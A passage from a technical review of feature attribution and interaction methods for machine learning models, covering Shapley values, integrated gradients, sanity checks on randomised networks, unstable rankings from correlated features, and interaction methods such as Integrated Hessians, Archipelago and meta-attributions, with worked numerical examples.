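| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | Rising |

Models A and B have the same score, but their outputs move in opposite directions at the input. Models A and C are identical from 0.5 upwards but have opposite scores. Changing the function between the input and the baseline can produce any score, whatever the model's behaviour near the input. The same construction works in a network with many features if the output depends on only one of them.

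None of these models contains an interaction, so an index that also scored pairs would give every pair zero and leave the feature's misleading score unchanged. The failure comes from requiring the scores to add up to the difference in the model's output between the input and a distant baseline. The gradient uses no baseline and need not add up to that difference, and it gives the correct direction if δ is small enough.

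How often the sign is wrong depends on the baseline. Take the curves ax² − x at x = 1, where a follows a standard normal distribution. The score and the slope have opposite signs for about 2 percent of these curves with a baseline of 0.8, and for about 31 percent if the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.75. Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25 to 50 percent for curves of this type. That range is correct for baselines with a mean of zero but far too high for the baseline of 0.8, which their stated conditions also allow.

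### Eight datasets

A worst-case theorem covers models that training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks, from different random starting points, on each of eight datasets. Five were tabular datasets on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone (a sea snail), and three were image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). Average test accuracy on the seven classification tasks ranged from 80 to 100 percent.

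They took 20 test examples from each dataset and moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. From the resulting outputs, they determined whether the output rose more when the feature went up or down, and whether it was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone, using 40 different thresholds.

SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The image test was especially hard because each pixel counted as a feature, and a single pixel seldom has much effect. Both questions also concern small changes, which favours methods that use only the area around the input. The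 experiment does not show that SHAP is useless for other questions, such as how a prediction differs from the average.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on the inputs relevant to it. For example, one can find out whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant by raising the income in the application and looking at the new prediction, which requires no attribution.

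Showing that a feature has no effect is harder, because the model could react to a value that nobody tried. This is easier to check if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose inputs and outputs both run from 0 to 1, and the output never changes faster than the feature does. An engineer wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can ever change the output by 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch of at least 0.01, which is a fifth of the 0.05 range. Testing one random value from that range therefore has at least a one-in-five chance of detecting the effect, and testing 11 detects it more than 90 percent of the time.

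The number of model evaluations needed to detect an effect grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect an effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. They show that no method could do much better in the worst case, though fewer evaluations may be enough for models with more structure.

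Restricting the model can also make the scores more informative. If the model must be additive and each feature's function can only rise or only fall, models B and C are impossible. With a single baseline point, a positive score for a feature above its baseline value then means that the function is rising. Additivity alone is not enough, since models A, B and C are all additive. For a linear model, all the methods in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments give the right answer.

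### Explanations of random networks

Several years earlier, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had proposed two tests of whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the new maps with the original. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them. In both tests, a map that explains what the original network learned should change substantially.

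Adebayo and colleagues applied the first test to Inception v3, an image network, and to smaller networks:

| Methods | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The object stays visible, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes |

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both produce pictures much like those of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

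The outline survives in the second group because these methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels are zero and score zero whatever the weights are, so even a network with random weights produces a map in the shape of the digit. A linear model with random weights does the same, so interactions cannot be the cause. In a network with one convolutional layer, the edges appear because the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active, and this pattern changes where the image changes.

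A method can pass the tests without being informative, as Sarpong and Commey point out, and failing them is not always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant object and its maps differed from those of a random network. The ordinary gradient also passed. The outcome of the test therefore depends on the data as well as the method.

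Newer methods can still fail. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomising the last three layers of the image network VGG16 left SplitLRP's ranking of pixels almost unchanged, with a correlation of about 1.00, although a measure of visual similarity fell to around 0.5. Complete randomisation raises a different difficulty. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that once all the weights of the network ResNet-50 were random, its output no longer changed when patches of the image were missing, so LIME and KernelSHAP gave constant maps. The comparison assigned these maps a similarity of zero by convention.

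### Dead salmon and other false discoveries

Methods that examine a network's internal activations have the same problem. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many components, each of which is rarely active. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares Adebayo and colleagues' findings with a 2025 result that some of these components seemed meaningful even in random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics found activity related to the people's emotions because they were applied to many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper recommends also running every interpretability method on randomised networks. If k of B random networks fit the explanation at least as well as the trained network does,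 the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). Twenty random networks can therefore give a p-value as low as 0.048. For attribution, the measure of fit could be the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the features.

The paper demonstrates this with probes, simple models used to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance. But at every layer, their performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network can pass on information that is already in the words, so a successful probe does not show that training put the information there.

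Even after comparison with random networks, several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well, a problem the paper calls non-identifiability. The two models with Shapley values of 3, 3 and 5 are a simple example. The paper recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Limiting the permitted forms reduces the number of explanations that fit. Allowing interactions increases it and makes false discoveries more likely unless there is also more evidence.

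### Correlated features and unstable rankings

The scores can also change when someone trains the same kind of model again. Suppose x1 and x2 are almost identical in the data. The models 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 and 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2 then make almost the same predictions, but they rank the two features in opposite orders. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can meet all three of these conditions:

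- **Faithful:** it agrees with the importance of the features in every model.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order. (This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of efficiency.)

The proof takes four lines. Suppose two models order a pair of features differently. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked their work in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their 305 formal theorems and lemmas also cover how large the disagreements can become, and writing them exposed two inconsistencies in the original assumptions. The central theorem's only assumption is that models disagree, so its practical importance depends on how often they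 do.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48 percent of comparisons between retrained tree models. Of all 435 pairs of features, 37 percent were unstable, meaning their order changed more than 10 percent of the time. Using the same test data each time reduced that share to 23 percent. For neural networks, 87 percent of pairs were unstable. Random sampling in KernelSHAP explains little of that, since only 11 percent of pairs were unstable when the calculation was repeated on one network.

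The ranking of two features becomes unstable only when they are both correlated and similar in importance. In a set of loan records, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and their order stayed stable.

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average the importance scores of many retrained models and report ties where the order remains unclear. With simulated data, averaging 25 models brought the rate of reversals below 1 percent. For the two tumour measurements, the rate fell only from 45 to 30 percent. It was zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so they probably had just one average and compared it with itself. Averaging also changes what the ranking describes. A bank that must justify a decision has to explain the model it used, and an average over other models may not match that model.

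Interactions do not cause the instability here either, since both models in the example are additive. Including them could make it worse, because near-copies produce spurious interactions that may appear in one trained model and not in the next.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Because of failures like these, Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when a decision can seriously harm someone, the model itself should be simple enough to understand. An explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a user may not know where. Heat maps also show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost the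 same.

Rudin rejects the belief that simple models must be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 items of information. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate. Such rules show how the features act jointly, which single scores cannot do. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they have proved that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

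The case for simple models is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin says that noise in such data often makes simple models as accurate as complex ones. But Rudin accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little or where a person can correct the output, and says that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models.

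Rudin also favours studying all the models that fit a dataset about equally well. This can show which features matter in every good model, in only some, or in none. That is more informative about the data than one unstable ranking, but it does not explain why a particular model made a particular prediction.

The recovery theorem shows that the scores for a low-order additive model are the model's own terms, so Rudin's objection that an explanation must differ from the model does not apply in that case. For other models, a complete set of dividends gives the exact output for every subset of features but is usually far too long to read.

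### Which failures would interactions repair?

Scoring interactions helps when a single score combines several effects. A 2021 study in *Nature* used Shapley values to decide which eligibility criteria for cancer trials affected patients' survival, and concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this inference as risky. Their proof about nearby values does not fit this case well, because a criterion either applies or does not. But a value near zero could hide an interaction, as the score of 0 for "good" did in "not good". A criterion might improve the results when combined with some criteria and worsen them with others, and scores for pairs could reveal this.

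| Failure | Main cause | Would scoring interactions help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions when features are missing | Scores divide interactions among features | Yes, if the index includes large enough groups |
| A score near zero for an influential feature | Effects cancel | Yes, if they come from interactions |
| Wrong direction near the input | Completeness and a distant baseline | No |
| Similar maps for trained and random networks | Multiplication by the input, or the network's architecture | No |
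| Rankings that change after retraining | Correlated features | No |

The remedy for the first two failures becomes harder to apply as interactions involve more features. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to measure interactions in checkerboard-shaped functions, in which all the features act together. Given enough samples, they could estimate the interaction precisely with three features, but with seven they could only detect it, even with up to a million samples for each value function. With too few samples, the estimates also showed nonexistent interactions among smaller groups of features.

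## Interactions from weights and derivatives, 2006 to 2026

Bordt and von Luxburg treated the model as a black box, so they could only study it by running it on many subsets of features. But a neural network's weights are known and its derivatives are quick to compute, and since 2006 researchers have tried to find interactions directly from these.

### Mixed second derivatives

In a smooth function, two features interact if the slope for one depends on the value of the other. The mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x1∂x2, measures this dependence. It is zero everywhere for an additive function, since the slope for x1 depends only on x1. For x1·x2² it is 2·x2. The discrete derivative measures the same dependence over large steps, from the baseline to the input.

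According to a survey by Tsang and colleagues, two researchers proposed this test in 2003 for regression models of yes-or-no outcomes. Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek applied it to neural networks in *Two-way interaction of input variables in the sensitivity analysis* (2006). They trained a network to predict the density of brown trout nests from ten features of the river, then examined every pair of features. The three most important pairs each combined the area of gravel suitable for spawning with one other feature, which was the slope of the water, the speed of the current at the bottom, or its speed at the surface.

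Networks of that period used smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. A network with ReLUs is instead made of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero within each piece and do not exist on the boundaries between pieces. For example, the slopes of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) are 0 when x1 + x2 is below 1 and 1 when it is above, so the mixed derivative is zero on both sides. Yet if x1 and x2 are each either 0 or 1, the output is nonzero only when both are 1, so it comes entirely from their interaction.

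Smooth networks can fail the test too, because a confident classifier is often almost flat around its training data. One remedy is to combine second derivatives from many inputs. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, applies this to networks that represent uncertainty in their weights, which helps to separate real interactions from noise.

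### Neural Interaction Detection

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, introduced Neural Interaction Detection, which uses the weights instead. The method relies on the fact that two features in a feedforward network can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit. Otherwise, they combine only in the final weighted sum, which is additive.

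By itself this rules out very little, because nearly all the weights in a trained network are nonzero. The method therefore ranks groups of features by the strength of their connections:

1. Train the network with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes unimportant weights towards zero.
2. For each unit in the first hidden layer, multiply the absolute weights along every path to the output and add up the results. This total, z, is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit's activation.
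3. Sort the features by the absolute size of their weights into the unit. Take the top two as a candidate group, then the top three, and so on.
4. Score each candidate as z times the smallest absolute weight in the group, and add up its scores from all the units.
5. Add the groups to an additive model, strongest first, until it predicts held-out data as well as the full network.

Suppose a unit has z = 2 and weights of 0.9, −0.6 and 0.1 from three features. The top pair scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the triple scores 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Using the smallest weight, unlike an ordinary average, ensures that a group scores zero at any unit that one of its members does not reach. Tsang and colleagues compared six kinds of average on ten test functions, and the minimum recovered more true interactions than any other.

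The sorting keeps the search small. A network with 30 features and 140 units in its first layer produces at most 4,060 candidates, out of more than a billion possible groups of features.

Tsang and colleagues tested how well the method ranked pairs in data generated from the ten functions. They measured the AUC, the probability that a true interaction ranks above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The method averaged 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves, 0.76 for RuleFit's statistic and 0.72 for two-way ANOVA.

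Main effects caused some of the errors, because a network can use shared units to represent them. A second version of the method therefore adds a small separate network for each feature. This raised the AUC on one function from 0.85 to 0.996 but lowered it on another from 0.98 to 0.70. The second function contains the square root of x8² + x9² + x10², which the sum of three separate curves can approximate quite well, so the small networks modeled a real interaction as separate main effects.

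On California house prices, the method ranked longitude and latitude as the strongest interaction. Adding two pairs of features to a model with only main effects closed 99 percent of the accuracy gap between that model and the full network. The particle physics data needed 11 groups, with an average of four features each. On a task of separating the letters A to M from N to Z, the method returned a single group containing all 16 features, from which a reader learns very little about how the network recognises letters.

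Two networks that compute the same function can have different weights, so the method can give them different interactions. For example, a network can compute x1 + x2 as

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2)

The pair then scores 2, although the function is additive. If the network instead uses two units for x1 and another two for x2, the pair scores 0. The penalty on the weights does not reliably prevent the false score, since the network with shared units has fewer weights. Tsang and colleagues also acknowledge difficulties with overlapping interactions such as x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3, which has three pairs but no triple.

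Liu, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Interactions from Neural Networks via Topological Analysis*, based another method on the observation about shared units. These methods rank interactions for the network as a whole, so they do not show which ones mattered for a single prediction.

### Contextual decomposition

In 2018, James Murdoch, Peter Liu and Bin Yu introduced contextual decomposition, which scores a phrase within a particular text. They designed it for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. The method splits every activation into a sum β + γ, where β comes from the phrase alone and γ includes everything that involves other words.

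Linear layers process the phrase's part, β, and the remainder, γ, separately. Where the network multiplies two activations, only the product β1·β2 is added to β, and the other terms go to γ. At a nonlinear function, the method averages over the two orders of adding the parts. Suppose the phrase contributes 2 and the other words −1 to the input of tanh, an S-shaped function. The phrase raises the output by 0.96 if added first and by 1.52 if added second, so it gets the average, 1.24. The value of β at the output is the phrase's score. Subtracting the scores for "not" and "good" from the score for "not good" gives their interaction.

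Chandan Singh, Murdoch and Yu extended the method to feedforward and convolutional networks. Their hierarchical version starts with small parts of the input and repeatedly merges neighbouring groups that interact strongly. The resulting tree can show, for instance, that a phrase is positive until it is merged with a negation.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) wrote in *Explaining Explanations* that contextual decomposition is not straightforward to apply to self-attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different words. This became a serious limitation as transformers replaced LSTMs.

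### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any network architecture. They noticed that the integrated gradients score for a feature is itself a function of the input, so integrated gradients can explain it in turn. If φ_i is the score for feature i, then

Γ_ij(x) = φ_j(φ_i(x))

is the part of that score due to feature j. They called the method Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of a function.

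For x1·x2² at (2, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give x1 a third of the output and x2 two thirds, or 6 and 12. Dividing each of these scores again in the same proportions gives four numbers:

| | Due to x1 | Due to x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of x1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Score of x2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

In general, the value for two different features is

Γ_ij = (x_i − x'_i)(x_j − x'_j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x' + αβ(x − x')) dα dβ

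so the method averages the mixed derivative at points between the baseline and the input. The value for a feature with itself also contains a first derivative:

Γ_ii = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + αβ(x − x')) dα dβ + (x_i − x'_i)² · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i² (x' + αβ(x − x')) dα dβ

In practice, a computer approximates the integrals with a sum. Janizek and colleagues needed fewer than 300 points for every problem they tried, and about 50 were often enough. If no single baseline is natural, the method can average over many baselines from the training data.

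Integrated Hessians inherits most of its axioms from integrated gradients. The interaction values Γ_ij sum to f(x) − f(x'), and row i sums to feature i's integrated gradients score. Features that equal their baseline values have no interactions. The method is linear in f, and features that play the same role and have the same values interact equally with every other feature. Unlike Neural Interaction Detection, it gives the same values for any two networks that compute the same function. For smooth networks, Γ_ij equals Γ_ji.

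If a feature interacts with no others, Γ_ii equals its score. Janizek and colleagues therefore interpret Γ_ii as the main effect that remains after subtracting the feature's interactions from its score.

### Smoothing the ReLU

Since the formula uses second derivatives, it would find no interactions in a ReLU network. Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation, SoftPlus, after training:

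SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx))

The constant β sets how sharply the curve bends, and at large β the curve is almost identical to ReLU. Its second derivative is then close to zero except in a narrow region around the bend, where it is very large. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1), replacing ReLU with this curve changes Γ_12 from 0 to about 0.17.

A lower β makes the integral easier to approximate. For a network with one layer and d features, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to d·β². But a lower β also makes the smoothed network differ more from the network the user wants to explain.

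### Tests of Integrated Hessians

One example of Integrated Hessians uses a network that computes XOR, so its output is high if exactly one of two features is on. With both features off as the baseline, integrated gradients give both features scores of zero when both are off and when both are on. Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two cases. When both features are on, each has a value of +5.48 with itself and −5.48 with the other. Second derivatives taken only at the input would not show this, because the network's output is flat there.

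For a larger test, Janizek and colleagues simulated data with ten features and 20 interacting pairs. They removed the interactions in the order each method ranked them, and measured how quickly the error of a retrained network rose. They did this for five kinds of interaction, including products, minimums and the tanh of a sum. On all five, Integrated Hessians did better than Neural Interaction Detection, contextual decomposition, second derivatives at the input and Archipelago's detector. It did about as well as two indices based on the Shapley value, which were much slower. With 500 features, even a rough estimate of the Shapley interaction index would have taken about 1,000 hours for 1,000 predictions.

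They also compared two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2 percent confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 percent confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "not". The interactions helped explain why the transformer was more accurate overall, with 91 percent of its answers correct compared with 82 percent.

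In a model of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, venetoclax had the largest single-feature scores, but its effect varied between samples. Integrated Hessians attributed some of the variation to a negative interaction with another drug, artemisinin. External data confirmed the interaction (p = 0.0002). This confirmation is stronger evidence than finding a plausible word pair, because it did not depend on what the researchers expected a sensible model to do.

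### Archipelago

In the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", Integrated Hessians gave the negative adjectives positive interactions with each other. Janizek and colleagues explain this as saturation, since each further adjective adds less. Tsang and colleagues objected to this pattern in *How does this interaction affect me?*, citing the example of "bad" and "awful". Their 2020 framework, Archipelago, uses departures from additivity only to detect interactions and assigns credit by a separate rule.

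The detector needs only the model's outputs. Checking a pair thoroughly would mean computing its discrete derivative in every context that the other features can form. Archipelago uses just two contexts, one with all the other features present and one with all of them absent:

strength of a pair = ½ · [Δ_ij(all others present)² + Δ_ij(all others absent)²]

Squaring prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. In the earlier example of "well done" with an eye-rolling emoji, "well" and "done" therefore have a strength of 1, although their Shapley interaction index is 0.

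The next step merges all interacting pairs that share a feature. Merging also finds larger interactions, since all the pairs within them interact too. "Well" and "done" each interact with the emoji, so all three form one group, whose credit is v(group) − v(none), or −1 here. If the final groups do not interact with each other, their credits add up to the prediction minus its baseline value.

With many features, merging could easily put nearly all of them in one group. Tsang and colleagues therefore kept only the three strongest pairs in a text and the five strongest in an image for their illustrations. The credits may no longer add up exactly, because weaker interactions remain between the groups.

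Archipelago can also miss interactions that depend on a mixture of present and absent features, because it uses only two contexts. Suppose a model returns 1 only if features 1, 2 and 3 are present and features 4 and 5 are absent. Archipelago detects the pair of 4 and 5 but none of the other nine pairs. Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases are unlikely, because blanks in a text should not interact specially with particular words. In their tests on the transformer BERT and the image network ResNet-152, adding random contexts to the original two soon made little further difference to the list of strongest pairs.

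On four simulated functions of 40 features, Archipelago ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair. Neural Interaction Detection and two Shapley-based indices did well on one function but performed close to chance on the other three. But the functions suited Archipelago. In one of them, an interaction appears only when 20 features are all present, and Archipelago checks that kind of context.

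### Agreement with human labels

Tsang and colleagues then compared the attributions with human judgements. For text, they used film reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of each phrase. For images, they tested whether the highest scores went to segments that people had labelled as the predicted object. The results below cover the top and bottom 10 percent of each method's scores.

| Method | Correlation with phrase ratings | AUC for image segments |
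|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Sampling version of contextual decomposition | 0.74 | |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.13 | |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.02 | 0.53 |

The comparison is uneven. A person who rates "bad, awful" judges how negative the whole phrase is, and Archipelago's attribution measures the same thing for the model. The last three methods in the table measure how far the phrase's effect differs from the sum of its words' effects. Janizek and colleagues replied that Archipelago's attribution is a Shapley value that treats each group as a single player, and that it measures something different. They therefore compared their method only with Archipelago's detector.

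The human labels also describe the text rather than the model, so an accurate explanation should disagree with the label when the model misclassifies a phrase. The results still show that interaction scores are a poor substitute for the total effect of each phrase when readers want to know which parts of a text a model treats as negative.

### How repeated methods leak

Another criticism is that Integrated Hessians counts part of an interaction as main effects. Take f = x1 + x1·x2² at (2, 3), with a baseline of zero. The output is 20, of which 2 is the main effect of x1 and 18 is the interaction. Integrated Hessians gives 4 to x1 alone, 8 to x2 alone and 4 + 4 = 8 to the pair, so it puts 10 of the 18 units of interaction into the single-feature terms. The 8 for x2 is especially misleading, because x2 has no effect when x1 is absent.

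This happens because the second round of integrated gradients moves both features away from the baseline together. The score of x2 depends on both x1 and x2, so the second round attributes part of that score to x2 itself, even though the score comes entirely from the interaction.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, worked out the exact shares. Integrated Hessians divides a product x1^a·x2^b as follows:

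- x1 alone gets a²/(a + b)²
- x2 alone gets b²/(a + b)²
- the pair gets 2ab/(a + b)²

Even for the simple product x1·x2, only half of the interaction goes to the pair. For x1^100·x2, 98 percent goes to the single features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that if a method is linear and meets a continuity condition, its treatment of products like these determines its results for every function with a convergent Taylor series.

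ReLU networks have the same problem after smoothing. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1), the two entries for the pair add up to about 0.35, and the other 0.65 goes to the features separately.

Leakage matters less if a user only wants to rank pairs. In the simulations by Janizek and colleagues, all the interactions in a dataset had the same form, so each pair probably lost a similar share and the ranking could stay the same. In real data, the share may vary between pairs, which could change the ranking. Either way, Γ_ii is not a main effect as defined in an additive model.

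The Shapley value has the same weakness when applied twice. In the example, it assigns 6.5 to x1 alone, 4.5 to x2 alone and 9 to the pair, so half of the interaction is credited to the single features instead of the pair. The game theorists Kjell Hausken and Matthias Mohr had already divided the Shapley value this way in 2001.

### More than two rounds

In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) apply integrated gradients three or more times to measure interactions among three or more features. Their second-order scores match those of Integrated Hessians. Each further round divides the previous scores among the features, so summing the third-order scores over all choices of one feature gives the second-order scores.

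They tested this on 500 simulated cases generated from

3·x1·x2·x3 + x4 + x5 + x5·x6 + x6·x7·x8

plus noise. The third-order scores from a fitted model recovered the pattern of interactions. In a model of house prices in Taipei, the distance to the metro, the number of shops nearby and the latitude appeared to act jointly for all three houses that they examined.

More rounds reduce the leakage into single features but do not remove it. Under Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's formula, two rounds assign a third of x1·x2·x3 to the single features. Three rounds assign 11 percent to the single features, 67 percent to pairs, and only 22 percent to the triple.

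### Sum of Powers and meta-attributions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's own solution for integrated gradients is called Sum of Powers. It first gives each feature its dividend, the change in output from adding that feature alone to the baseline. To score a pair, it keeps one feature present and measures how much the other changes that feature's integrated gradients score, then swaps their roles and adds the two results. In the example, this correctly gives 2 to x1, 0 to x2 and 18 to the pair.

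Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, extend the idea to any attribution method that can run on inputs with missing features. They treat the score of feature i as the payoff in a new game, in which i is always present and the other features are the players:

ν_i(S) = φ_i(S ∪ i)

A meta-attribution, written j → i, is the Shapley value of feature j in this game. It measures how much feature j changes the attribution of feature i, averaged over subsets of the other features. The individual effect of i is its attribution when no other feature is present. This effect and the meta-attributions to i add up to i's original attribution. Genomics researchers had used a similar idea in 2018, measuring how changing one position in a DNA sequence altered the attribution of another.

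In the example, integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 2 when x2 is absent and 8 when x2 is present, so x2 → x1 is 6. Adding x1 raises the score of x2 from 0 to 12, so x1 → x2 is 12.

| Method | x1 alone | x2 alone | x2 → x1 | x1 → x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Meta-attributions of gradient times input | 2 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 56 |
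| Meta-attributions of integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Meta-attributions of the Shapley value | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 20 |

All three versions of meta-attribution separate the main effects correctly. Each also keeps the faults of the method it starts from, so the version based on gradient times input gives numbers that add up to 56 when the output is 20. In the versions based on integrated gradients and the Shapley value, only the division into directions is new. With integrated gradients, adding the two directions gives the same total as Sum of Powers. With the Shapley value, adding them gives the Shapley-Taylor index, which divides the prediction among single features and pairs.

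A direction describes how an attribution method responds to the model, and it is not evidence that one feature acts on another inside the model. With the Shapley value, the two directions are always equal. For "not good", each word changes the other's score by −2, so the method does not show that "not" modifies "good" rather than the reverse. With integrated gradients, the difference between 6 and 12 comes from the square in x2², so it depends on how the data represent that feature, just as the original scores do.

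### Language and vision-language models

For language models, Baniecki and colleagues applied the method to AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. They studied how Google's Gemma 3 responded to several prompts. In a question about a vegan recipe, AttnLRP assigned the highest attributions to "recipe", "vegan" and "butter", while the meta-attributions also identified the pair "honey" and "butter". In a radiology prompt, "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" lowered that of "embolism".

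They also checked how many word pairs the method recovered from a list that people had labelled as interacting. Baniecki and colleagues describe this part of their work as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts. It does not test whether removing the highlighted pairs changes the model's output as the scores predict, so it is weak evidence that the interactions are faithful to the model.

The evidence is stronger for vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which measure how well a text matches an image. Baniecki and colleagues gave the model a grid of four photographs and a text naming one to four of the objects in them. They measured how much of the interaction between words and image patches fell on the right pairs, such as the word "koala" and the patches showing the koala. Random interaction scores would get 0.25 on this measure.

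| Method, applied to CLIP | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Meta-attributions of attention maps | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Meta-attributions of Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| FIxLIP, based on game-theoretic interactions | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| exCLIP, based on second-order gradients | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The single-feature methods produce one map for the whole text, so when the text names all four objects, the map cannot show which word belongs to which picture. Their drop to 0.25 is therefore weak evidence about their quality. FIxLIP and exCLIP are fairer comparisons because they also score pairs. The best meta-attributions did slightly better than both on CLIP. On the larger model MetaCLIP-2 with four objects, they tied with exCLIP at 0.86, although exCLIP took much longer to compute.

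Meta-attributions need a lot of computation when there are many features, because each one requires attributions for many subsets of the input. Baniecki and colleagues compute them exactly for fewer than 20 features and recommend sampling for longer inputs. In their vision-language tests, they needed few subsets because they formed them only from the words of a short text, not from the hundreds of image patches.

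## Shapley values for pairs and larger groups, 2018 to 2023

The Shapley-Taylor index is one of several ways to extend the Shapley value to groups of features. The Shapley interaction index of 1999 scored groups, but its values do not add up to the prediction. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers proposed several indices whose values do. These indices all give the ordinary Shapley values when an explanation contains only single features, but their values can differ when it includes pairs.

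### Why the four axioms are not enough

Suppose a model returns 1 if all four of its features are present and 0 otherwise. If an explanation scores only single features, the Shapley axioms allow only one set of scores. The features play the same role, so symmetry requires their scores to be equal. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to 1, so each feature gets 1/4.

If the explanation also scores pairs, symmetry gives all six pairs the same score b, and efficiency requires

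4a + 6b = 1

This equation does not determine the two scores uniquely. Its solutions include 0 and 1/6, −1/2 and 1/2, and 1/16 and 1/8. The last solution comes from applying the Shapley value twice, as in the previous section. The dummy axiom does not narrow the choice, because all four features matter.

Every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games like this one, so to define a linear index, one only has to decide how to share a dividend of 1 for groups of each size. The new indices differ only in this decision.

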